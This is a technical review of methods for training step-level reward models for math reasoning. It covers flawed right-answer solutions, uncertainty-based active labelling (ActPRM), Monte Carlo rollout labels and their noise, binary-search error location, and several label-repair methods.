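Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are common. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models from the Qwen and Llama families solve competition-style problems, then used a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, to check the reasoning. It judged 20% to 40% of the solutions with right answers to be flawed. On a separate set of right-answer solutions labelled by experts, 85% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, and it caught 91% of the flawed ones. Its estimate is therefore unlikely to be badly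 wrong, though its accuracy may differ on other problems.

The rate of flawed reasoning among solutions with right answers depends heavily on the type of question. Ding and colleagues read small samples of such solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model and found unreliable reasoning in 4 of 20 for AIME 2024, 1 of 20 for AIME 2025 and 10 of 20 for GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer much more easily than an AIME answer. Stronger models have the problem too. Physicists and model-based reviewers working with Yeadon and colleagues found a genuine error in 24 of 154 physics solutions with right answers by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

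Higher figures need some caution. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50% to 69% of right-answer solutions from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters contain faulty reasoning. Its average for grade-school arithmetic is 55%, whereas ProcessBench's experts found faulty steps in only 3.5% of right-answer solutions to such problems. Different models generated the solutions, but a gap this wide suggests that the paper's reasoning score is much stricter than the experts' judgments.

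Flawed solutions with right answers become a larger share of all flawed solutions as generators improve. When Ding and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose, but about 30% of its right answers still came from flawed solutions. At that rate, a generator with 50% accuracy reaches right answers through flawed solutions 15% of the time and wrong answers 50% of the time. At 80% accuracy, it does so 24% and 20% of the time, so a filter for wrong answers would miss more than half of all flawed solutions. The problem may be worse for models that reason at length, since *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most of the faulty steps in their reasoning don't affect the final answer.

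The small-scale experiment could include some flawed solutions with right answers, because the 20% share in its mix was not limited to wrong answers. But it measured success by best-of-N accuracy, which checks only the final answer and so counts these solutions as successes. The 2.6-fold estimate therefore does not measure how well a scorer finds their errors.

Knowing the correct answer doesn't help a labeller find errors in solutions that reach it. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the correct answer and asked them to look for errors. The models' detection rate rose by 30 percentage points for flawed solutions with wrong answers, but did not improve for flawed solutions with right answers.

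To collect the missing cases directly, Ding and colleagues gathered 85,000 solutions with right answers, had Qwen3-32B locate the first error, if any, in each, and kept a solution only if three separate attempts agreed on the location. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on this data raised its F1 from 81.2 to 89.4 at detecting flawed solutions with right answers, and from 77.1 to 83.3 on ProcessBench. They did not train a comparison model on the same number of wrong answers, so the gain may come from extra training on error-finding in general rather than from the choice of solutions. Their method also has to label many solutions that turn out to be sound, because there is no wrong answer to guarantee an error.

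### Sound steps that the scorer rejects

Searching for convincing wrong solutions targets errors that the scorer accepts. It does little about the opposite mistake, a low score for a correct but unusual step. One such step is enough to give a right solution a low rank, and both the right answer and the low rank make the solution less likely to be selected for labelling. The same step might occur early in a wrong solution, but its low score would make that solution less likely to be selected too.

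In best-of-N, the scorer can reject a correct solution without harm as long as other correct candidates remain. Such a rejection matters much more on hard problems, where there may be only one or two correct candidates. A search that drops partial solutions with low scores may discard the right approach before the generator can finish it.

Lightman and colleagues give some evidence that their scorer can recognise rare solutions. It ranked a correct trigonometric derivation first on a problem that the generator solved in only 0.1% of attempts. But the researchers picked this example by hand, and their published examples of the scorer's mistakes are all errors it accepted, so these examples don't show how often it rejects correct work.

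Developers could also do the reverse and label right-answer solutions that get low scores. A low score on a right answer is weaker evidence of a scorer error, because a right answer doesn't prove that every step is right, whereas a wrong answer proves that some step is wrong. Since 20% to 40% of right-answer solutions are flawed, many of the low scores would be correct, and developers would need step labels to identify which.

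## Does labelling what the scorer is unsure about reach the errors it is sure about?

Finding convincing wrong answers requires a reference answer for every problem, but finding solutions the scorer is unsure about requires only the scorer's own outputs. ActPRM, a method from Duan and colleagues, uses this uncertainty to choose which solutions to label. It reached the same F1 with half the labels, but it skips any solution whose errors the scorer confidently accepts.

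### Selection by mean and spread

ActPRM attaches many small classifiers, called heads, to one shared language model. Each head takes the same internal representation of a step and outputs its own probability that the step is correct. The heads start from different random weights, and a penalty for moving far from those weights helps keep them different. The benefit of adding heads levelled off at about 32.

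For each step, ActPRM computes the mean μ of the heads' outputs and their standard deviation σ. A step counts as uncertain if

$$\max(\mu,\,1-\mu) < 0.95 \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma > 0.005.$$

So a step is uncertain if its mean lies between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the heads disagree even slightly. Using both tests worked better than using either one alone. Training then goes through the pool in batches:

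1. The heads score every step of every solution in the batch.
2. In each solution, ActPRM finds the first predicted error, which is the first step with a mean below 0.5. It ignores all later steps.
3. It keeps the solution if any step up to that point is uncertain, and otherwise discards it unlabelled.
4. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, reads each solution that remains and locates the first error.
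5. The scorer trains on these labels before the next batch.

Labelling only the steps the scorer is unsure about can save labels, but it is efficient only where the scorer's confidence about the other steps is justified. If the scorer gives a step probability p of being correct and the label is y, the training loss produces a correction of size |p − y|. When the scorer's probabilities are accurate, this averages 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.99, so the average correction is about 25 times as large for the uncertain step. But if half the steps of some kind that score 0.99 are wrong, the average correction for them is also 0.5.

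### The same F1 with half the labels

Duan and colleagues first tested ActPRM on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, with one solution to each. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on all the labels had an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench. ActPRM matched this with half the labels, scoring 3.3% higher than random selection did with the same number, and finished at 68.0 with 62.5% of the labels. The researchers chose the two thresholds from twelve combinations by comparing ProcessBench results, which probably inflates the headline figures a little, but most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

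Duan and colleagues then used the trained scorer to filter 1,061,763 new solutions. It kept 563,030 (53%), and further training on these raised its F1 to 75.0, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scorer of the same size. They estimate that ActPRM's labels took only 6% as many tokens to produce as Qwen's. Most of that saving comes from how each solution is labelled, rather than from selecting which ones to label. By their estimates, the Qwen recipe uses about 24,000 tokens per solution, mainly on rollouts from every step, while one QwQ-32B judgement uses about 1,900.

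To isolate the effect of selection, Duan and colleagues also trained one scorer on 256,000 of the solutions the filter had kept and another on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool, using the same labeller for both. The scorer trained on the selected solutions did consistently better. This is good evidence that a scorer learns more on average from solutions it is unsure about, but some of the solutions it is confident about may still contain errors that matter.

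The random set would have included about 120,000 solutions that the filter had discarded. Since QwQ-32B labelled these too, the share it found flawed would give a direct estimate of how many confident mistakes the filter misses. Duan and colleagues don't report that share.

The gain may also be limited to reasoning similar to the training data. Qwen models generated all the training solutions and part of ProcessBench. On PRMBench, a test whose errors come from altering correct steps, ActPRM scored 65.5, the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

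### A flawed solution that every head accepts

The algebra solution from the introduction expands a bracket incorrectly and ends with x = 7 instead of 14. Suppose the 32 heads' scores for each of its five steps have a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.003. No step has a mean below 0.5, so ActPRM checks all five. Each mean is above 0.95 and each standard deviation is below 0.005, so ActPRM discards the solution, and no label corrects the scorer's mistake.

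A small disagreement between the heads would have prevented this. If half of them had given the faulty step 0.98 and the other half 1.00, the mean would still have been 0.99, but the standard deviation would have been 0.01 and the solution would have gone to the labeller. A mistake with such a high mean score reaches the labeller only if the heads' scores differ.

Lightman and colleagues searched for convincing wrong answers, a method they estimated to be 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. It would easily catch this solution, because the product of the step scores is 0.95, which would rank it near the top of the solutions with wrong answers. But the search depends on knowing that the answer should be 14. If a second slip had changed the final 7 to 14, both methods would miss the solution.

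ActPRM does better on some correct steps that the scorer rejects. If a correct but unusual step has a mean score of 0.3, it counts as uncertain and the solution gets a label, even if its final answer is right. But if every head gives that step 0.01, ActPRM treats it as a certain error and ignores everything after it. Where reference answers exist, a team could combine the two methods by labelling both uncertain solutions and high-scoring wrong ones.

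### Does disagreement reveal mistakes?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement between models predicted their errors poorly. They trained several copies of one pretrained model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Labelling the comparisons on which the copies disagreed most did no better than labelling random ones. When they used a model with known probabilities as the labeller, the correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36.

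Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. ActPRM's heads can differ even less, since they share everything below the final layers. If those shared layers represent a faulty step the same way as a sound one, adding heads won't help. Other kinds of reward model still use this design. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, estimates uncertainty from many heads on a single frozen model.

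ActPRM's advantage over random selection shows that uncertainty can still be useful for step scoring. One possible reason is that a step in a mathematical solution usually has a definite right label, whereas people often disagree about summaries, so labelling an uncertain comparison of summaries may teach a model little.

Some evidence also suggests that step scorers are overconfident. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for partial solutions with the share of rollouts that went on to reach the right answer. The scores were often too high, especially for weaker generators and for hard problems unlike the training data. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) describes the same tendency. But a weak generator can fail after a sound start, so a score that overestimates the chance of success may still be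 right about the steps so far.

Better calibration would not necessarily show labellers the scorer's confident mistakes. If a correction lowers all high scores but preserves their order, a faulty step that ranked near the top will still rank near the top.

### How selection can miss a whole cluster

Active learning methods let a model choose which examples to label, which can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta, 2011) gives the example of a learner finding a cut-off on a line, with negative examples to its left and positive ones to its right. If a perfect cut-off exists, binary search can find it with about 20 labels, while random labelling would need a million.

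But he also shows how a learner that queries only the points nearest its current cut-off can go permanently wrong. In his example, the points form four groups, and no cut-off separates the labels perfectly.

| Group, from left to right | Share of points | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

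A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups, which puts the first cut-off in group 3, near the centre. The learner then queries the nearest unlabelled point, which is also in group 3, as is every later query. The cut-off eventually settles in the middle of that group and misclassifies all of group 2, for an error of 5%. A cut-off to the left of group 2 would misclassify only the negative half of group 3, for an error of 2.5%. Further queries never correct this, because the learner is confident about group 2 and doesn't query it.

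Ten random labels at the start would miss group 2 about 60% of the time, while a hundred would almost always include it. But if an error occurs in only 1 of 10,000 solutions, even 5,000 random labels have a 61% chance of missing it.

A neural scorer is more flexible than a single cut-off because training on other solutions can change its predictions for a neglected group. The scorer may then become uncertain about that group, so its solutions get labelled. But ActPRM filtered its million solutions only once, so it never reconsidered any group discarded at that stage.

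### Ways to reach confident mistakes

Dasgupta's remedy is to consider every cut-off that could still be the best given the labels so far, and to query a point whenever two of them disagree about it. After the initial sample, any cut-off between the two large groups is still possible, so the learner will query group 2. ActPRM's heads roughly approximate this method, but 32 heads on one shared model represent only a few of the scorers that could fit the same labels.

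A simpler safeguard is to label a random sample of the solutions the scorer is confident about. If ActPRM had labelled 5% of the 498,733 solutions it discarded, it would have needed about 25,000 more labels, an increase of 4%. If 1% of the discarded solutions contained errors, the sample would have included about 250 confident mistakes. It would also have given an estimate of how common such mistakes were.

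*Importance Weighted Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, corrects for uneven sampling by weighting each labelled example by the inverse of its chance of selection. Here the random labels would count 20 times and the others once, and the weighted loss would on average equal the loss over the whole pool. Large weights make training noisier, though, and 25,000 random labels would include only two or three examples of an error that occurs in 1 of 10,000 solutions.

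Diversity criteria spread labels across every group of similar solutions. Ideally, all the solutions in a group share the same correct label, so a pool with five groups needs only five labels. But a flawed solution may closely resemble sound ones, in which case grouping by similarity won't separate them.

Varying the problems is easier. Duan and colleagues got an F1 of 67.3 by training on 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem, compared with 57.5 for PRM800K, which has more solutions but far fewer problems. They credit the variety of problems, although the generators and labellers also differed.

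People can also search for confident mistakes directly. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier for hate speech or adult content would misclassify. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong label, up to 50 cents per page, and other people checked the submissions. For comparison, the researchers inspected a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's range of confidence scores.

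For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages the classifier had passed with full confidence, whereas most of the sampled errors were near misses.

Attenberg and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the pages that each method had found. A classifier trained on the workers' pages did well on other pages of that kind, so these errors were not just isolated cases. But it did poorly on the sampled pages, and the classifier trained on those did poorly on the workers' pages. In this setting, at least, training on near misses did little to correct confident mistakes.

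Unlike selection rules, workers can look beyond an existing pool, but they may still need guidance on where to look. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives them readable rules that approximate how a model makes its confident predictions. For step scorers, workers would also need enough mathematical skill to write flawed solutions that look sound, so each example would probably cost much more to collect than a web page.

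Another option is to train a separate model to predict where confident judgements are wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for reinforcement learning without reference answers. Such methods usually treat the most common answer among a model's own solutions as correct, but training reinforced wrong majority answers until it collapsed. Wang and colleagues used the true labels they had already collected to train small classifiers to predict where the majority was wrong and how much a true label would change the training signal. With true labels for 20% of the problems, this consistently beat training on majority answers alone.

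Their criterion misses unanimous mistakes. The training method rewards each solution relative to the others, so if all the solutions give the same wrong answer, none of them gets a training signal, with or without the true label. The measured gain from buying that label is therefore zero.

### Redundancy in labelled data

Removing repetitive solutions can free part of a labelling budget for random checks. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* measured repetition in a dataset of about 565,000 solutions to problems that include images. Each of the dataset's 3.17 million steps has 16 rollouts and counts as correct if at least one of them reaches the right answer.

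The paper trained two models on random subsets and on subsets chosen by a rule. The table shows their F1 for judging individual steps, which is not comparable with ProcessBench F1.

| Share of the data | InternVL2.5-8B, random | InternVL2.5-8B, selected | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
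| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | – | 65.6 | – |

Trained on a random 5% of the solutions, InternVL came within two points of its full-data result, while Qwen needed about 25%. Selection helped most when data was scarce, adding almost 11 points for Qwen at 5%. At 50%, it added no more than a point for either model.

The rule ranks each solution by

$$\big(p(1-p)+0.05\big)\,R,$$

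where p is the share of its steps labelled correct and R is the average rollout success rate of those steps. If three of four steps have positive labels and their rollouts succeed 80% of the time, the solution scores 0.19. If all four have positive labels, it scores at most 0.05. The rule therefore favours solutions that mix correct and incorrect steps, which make up only 7.67% of the dataset. R lowers the rank of solutions whose positive labels may rest on one or two lucky rollouts.

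The rule uses labels rather than the scorer's confidence, so it can select an error that the scorer would accept, as long as no rollout recovered from it.

The paper attributes the early plateau mainly to noisy labels, which limit training more than a shortage of examples does. A dataset that repeats common kinds of reasoning would also produce a plateau, and in either case the plateau doesn't show that the dataset covers rare errors. If the dataset lost most of its examples of a rare error, the scorer could become unable to recognise that error while its average F1 barely changed.

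## How can the first wrong step be located automatically, and how often is the location wrong?

Once a team has chosen a solution to label, it has to find the solution's first error. Lightman and colleagues paid people to do this, and Duan and colleagues used a strong reasoning model. Monte Carlo labelling, a common automatic method, relies on how often a generator can still reach the known answer after a step, without judging the step itself.

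### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used this method to train step scorers without human labels. Each completion of a prefix, sampled through to a final answer, is a rollout. To label step t, the generator writes k rollouts from the point just after that step. The Monte Carlo estimate is

$$c_t = \frac{\text{number of rollouts that reach the right answer}}{k}.$$

A soft label is c_t. A hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.

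In the algebra example from the introduction, the third step is 5x = 2(3x − 7). Most rollouts from there would expand the bracket correctly and end with x = 14. The fourth step wrongly gives 5x = 6x − 7, and a rollout that continues from there ends with x = 7. Step 3 therefore gets a positive label and step 4 gets a zero, the same labels a person would give.

But the Monte Carlo label measures whether the generator can still succeed, which is different from whether the step is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that training a step scorer on these labels turns it partly into a value model, the usual term for a model that predicts future success.

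### Searching by halves

Labelling every step takes k rollouts per step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, cut this cost with a binary search. Their method, OmegaPRM, starts from a solution with a wrong final answer, so there must be an error somewhere. Suppose the solution has eight steps, the first error is in step 7, and each test uses eight rollouts:

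1. The generator writes eight rollouts from the end of step 4. Some reach the right answer, so the first error must be in steps 5 to 8.
2. It writes eight more from the end of step 6. Some succeed again, which leaves steps 7 and 8.
3. It writes eight from the end of step 7. None succeeds, so step 7 is the first error.

The search uses 24 rollouts, while testing all eight steps would use 64. The saving is larger for longer solutions, because doubling the number of steps adds only one test. Luo and colleagues aimed to divide each solution into about 16 pieces, which takes four tests and 32 rollouts instead of 128. They divided solutions by length rather than by meaning, so a located "step" can begin in the middle of an argument. OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts in a tree and searches the incorrect ones for further errors.

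The search starts from a wrong final answer, so it can't find the error in a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Labelling every step by rollouts doesn't help much either, because near the end of such a solution the answer is almost settled, and most rollouts succeed even if an earlier step was wrong.

### Correct prefixes that fail and flawed ones that succeed

The search finds the first wrong step every time only if at least one rollout succeeds from every correct prefix it tests and none succeeds from a flawed one. Luo and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that in practice every rollout from a correct prefix can fail and a rollout from a flawed one can succeed.

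If a single rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With eight rollouts, this gives the following chances of a positive label.

| Success rate of one rollout | Chance of a positive label |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

Rollouts can mislabel both correct and flawed prefixes. If the problem is hard and the generator finishes it from a correct prefix only 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the correct prefix gets a negative label. If the generator notices a mistake in a flawed prefix and recovers 10% of the time, at least one of the eight rollouts succeeds 57% of the time, and the flawed prefix gets a positive label.

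The formula depends on the success rate p but not on whether the prefix is correct. A correct prefix and a flawed one with the same success rate therefore get positive labels equally often, and no number of rollouts can separate them. With 32 rollouts and a success rate of 10%, both get a positive label 97% of the time, so the label is wrong for 3% of such correct prefixes and 97% of such flawed ones.

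Requiring more than one successful rollout would reject more flawed prefixes, but also more correct ones. Zhang and colleagues tried cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million training samples. Results got worse as the cut-off rose, both on ProcessBench and in choosing among eight candidates. They recommend counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeds.

To reduce both kinds of error, Luo and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each problem before collecting any labels, and dropped problems with no right answers or no wrong ones. This removes most of the problems that the generator rarely solves, since a problem with a 1% success rate has only a 28% chance of being kept. But a problem with a 10% success rate has a 97% chance, and tests on its early steps can still easily fail. The filter also leaves the scorer without examples from the hardest problems.

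### One wrong verdict at the midpoint

A binary search never goes back to the half it has discarded. Suppose that the first error in the eight-step solution is in step 7, and that rollouts from its correct prefixes succeed 10% of the time. There is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts from the end of step 4 fail. The search then moves to steps 1 to 4, all of which are correct. If the remaining tests succeed, it settles on step 4. Step 4 is then labelled as wrong in the training set, and the real error in step 7 gets no label.

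Recovery can instead send the search past the first error. Suppose the first error is in step 2 and the generator recovers from it 10% of the time. There is a 57% chance that at least one rollout from the end of step 4 succeeds. If one does, the search marks steps 1 to 4 as correct, including the error, and looks for a mistake in steps 5 to 8. The search always ends on a single step, so the output doesn't reveal whether the chosen half contained the first error.

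If rollouts never recover from an error and the tests are independent, the chance of finding the error in step 7 is 32%, because the tests after steps 4 and 6 must both succeed. Testing every step and taking the first one that fails would find it only 3% of the time, because six tests in a row would have to succeed.

It is better to use all 64 rollouts to find the last prefix with a successful rollout, then mark the next step as the first error. If the generator can't recover from mistakes, a success after step 6 proves that the first six steps were right, even if the rollouts from an earlier prefix all failed by bad luck. This rule finds the error 57% of the time. But if the generator can recover, one lucky rollout from late in the solution makes the rule treat every earlier mistake as correct, so the best rule depends on how often the generator corrects itself.

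### Agreement with human labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels on test solutions from PRM800K. Across seven generators from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the Monte Carlo labels matched the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, so at least a third were wrong. If this test set has the same mix as the bulk of PRM800K, where 74% of steps are correct, marking every step correct would have matched the human labels more often than the Monte Carlo method did.

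Larger generators didn't help. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 66.5%. Size may have made so little difference because a stronger generator reaches the right answer from more of the correct prefixes, but also from more of those containing a mistake. These error rates may be higher than on ordinary solutions, since most of PRM800K is wrong solutions that a scorer had rated highly.

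Xie and colleagues also give an example of each kind of error from a scorer trained on Monte Carlo labels. In one solution, a step correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, but the scorer gave it only 40 out of 100. In the other, the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A step wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime, and the scorer gave it 89.

### Rollouts, a model judge and people compared

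Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter scorers on labels from three sources. Two of the scorers were trained on the same 860,000 samples and differed only in the labels. One set of labels came from rollouts by Qwen2.5-Math models, and the other from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model prompted to check every step. The table shows F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, from the easiest problems to the hardest.

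| Labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels did best on grade-school arithmetic, where a generator can finish almost any correct prefix. On OlympiadBench, the judge's labels gave twice the F1 of Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions, which is strong evidence that the Monte Carlo labels caused much of the failure there. The advantage of human labels is harder to interpret because PRM800K also differs in its problems and solutions.

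On OlympiadBench, the scorer trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels passed only 41% of the correct solutions, compared with 97% for the one trained on the judge's labels. We would expect this if many correct prefixes on hard problems got negative labels because the generator couldn't finish them. But Monte Carlo labels don't always make a scorer too strict. The scorer trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data, which also has Monte Carlo labels, passed 94% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but located only 7% of the errors.

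The ranking reversed when the scorers chose among eight candidate solutions. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the chosen answer was right 65.9% of the time with the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. These differences are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Because this test counts only final answers, detecting the faulty step doesn't improve a scorer's result and may lower it.

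ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A scorer trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s Monte Carlo labels located the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four sources, and one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Monte Carlo labels are therefore a particularly poor choice for a team that wants to catch such errors.

Another comparison supports the view that scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels learn to predict success. These scorers ranked solutions better by the last step's score alone than by the product or minimum of all the step scores, while scorers trained on human or judge labels did worse with the last step's score alone. An estimate of future success at the last step takes the whole solution into account, whereas a judgement about one step does not.

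### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Rollouts and a model judge tend to make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A scorer trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

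Hard and soft labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were substantially better after the filter cut these to 1.5 million. Soft labels give many correct steps a target below 1, which makes those steps harder to distinguish from wrong ones. Soft labels are also imprecise, since an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of 18 percentage points when the true success rate is 50%. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better on their own small test set, with 70.1% accuracy against 63.3% for hard labels. Their labels weren't filtered this way, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

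The Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scorers were trained on this filtered data. The filter is probably the best-supported of the repairs, but it reduces coverage. Suppose each method finds the right step in 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and that their errors are independent and rarely fall on the same step. The methods would then agree on about 81% of the easy solutions and 25% of the hard ones. A pool split evenly between easy and hard solutions would be about 76% easy after filtering.

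Requiring agreement also doesn't catch errors that both methods miss. If the judge accepts a faulty step and the rollouts from it still reach the correct answer, the filter keeps the solution with that step labeled as correct.

### Discounting rollouts that correct themselves

Several groups have tried to repair noisy labels rather than discard them. *SCAN* (2025) introduced a confidence metric to study how noise is distributed in Monte Carlo labels, and combined it with training that tolerates wrong labels. Xie and colleagues address rollouts that reach the right answer by recovering from a wrong step. A language model checks each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrected the step in question. If there is one, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the checker, agreement with human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%, so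 about three steps in ten were still mislabelled.

The second part of their method changes labels during training. They train a scorer, compare its score r for each step with the current label y, and replace y with r wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. They then retrain on the new labels and repeat, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

The two repairs raised the F1 of a 7-billion-parameter scorer on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3 and then to 57.4, using the same 128,000 solutions throughout. Nearly all the gain on hard problems came from catching more errors. On OlympiadBench, the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer located the error rose from 12.6% to 35.8%, but the share of correct solutions it passed rose only from 60.1% to 60.5%. The method seems to have done little about correct steps that got negative labels because the problem was hard.

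Replacing labels with the scorer's predictions is also risky when an error is convincing. If the label correctly marks a step as wrong but the scorer gives the step 0.95, the difference exceeds the threshold, and 0.95 becomes the new label. Xie and colleagues argue that strong disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad prediction. That may be true for most steps, but it is least likely to hold where the scorer has seen few examples. Labels collected because the scorer was wrong would therefore be among the first to be replaced.

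### Labels from changes in the answer's probability

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, dispense with most rollouts. They ask a language model how probable the right answer A is before and after it sees a step, and do the same for M plausible wrong answers. The label for step s in problem q is based on

$$\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}.$$

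Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers that of a single wrong answer from 0.20 to 0.10. The first term is log 3, or 1.10, and the second is log 0.5, or −0.69, so the step scores 1.10 − (−0.69) = 1.79. Lee and colleagues rescale these scores to between 0 and 1 and use them as soft labels.

The comparison with wrong answers is essential, because a scorer that used only the first term ranked correct steps above incorrect ones less often than random ranking would.

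On 10,000 samples, the method took 84% less time than Monte Carlo labelling and generated 98% fewer tokens. A scorer trained on 80,000 solutions labelled this way had an F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. Using rollouts for the first step alone raised the method's F1 to 36.8. The advantage in quality is less certain than the reduction in time and tokens. On ProcessBench's MATH problems, the two kinds of label were almost equally good at ranking correct steps above incorrect ones, with areas under the curve of 0.765 and 0.759, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

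This label still measures progress towards the answer. A correct step that restates earlier work hardly changes any probability, so it scores close to zero, well below a step that moves the solution forward. Lee and colleagues left very hard problems out of the dataset because every step's reward falls to zero, which leaves the scorer nothing to learn from.

### Tracking errors and recoveries separately

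A Monte Carlo label on a single step can't express that a solution went wrong and later recovered. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build this possibility into the scorer. For each step, it estimates a break probability α, the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability β, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If v is the probability that the reasoning is valid, then

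$$v_t = v_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-v_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

Suppose the reasoning so far is valid with probability 0.95, and the next step has a 0.90 probability of breaking valid reasoning and a 0.10 probability of repairing invalid reasoning. The probability that the reasoning is valid then falls to 0.10. If the following step corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.80, the probability of validity rises to 0.82.

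Gan and colleagues trained this model without Monte Carlo labels, using human step labels from a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labeled only by whether the result was right. The validity after the last step depends on every earlier step, so training on a result label also adjusts the earlier break and repair estimates.

With both step and result labels, a 4-billion-parameter scorer reached an F1 of 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 with step labels alone and 56.2 with result labels alone. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered F1 by 1.3 points and beam search accuracy by 3.3 points. Repair is probably more useful in search because a partial solution that has recovered from a mistake may still be worth continuing, whereas ProcessBench tests only whether the scorer finds the first error.

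PRM800K's labels still stop at the first error, so the model has to learn about repairs almost entirely from whether the final answer is right. If a solution contains a mistake but ends with the right answer, the model can fit that result either by assigning a high break probability followed by a high repair probability, or by failing to detect the mistake. To check the estimates, Gan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. The repair scores were generally higher where Qwen3-32B identified a recovery, which is encouraging, although its judgements can also be wrong.

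### Adding data where the labels are worst

Existing data has too few hard problems and too few solutions that contain a corrected mistake, so a team that wants to widen coverage will often collect more of both. Monte Carlo labels are least reliable on these problems and solutions, and the errors don't average out as more data is collected.

When a scorer trains on many similar steps, its score for them approaches the share that have positive labels. With eight rollouts per label, if rollouts from correct prefixes succeed 5% of the time, only 34% of those prefixes get a positive label. The score then approaches 0.34, and the scorer rejects correct work. Training on more labeled prefixes only brings the score closer to 0.34. A positive label becomes more likely than a negative one when the success rate exceeds about 8%, so most correct prefixes below that rate and most flawed prefixes above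 it get the wrong label.

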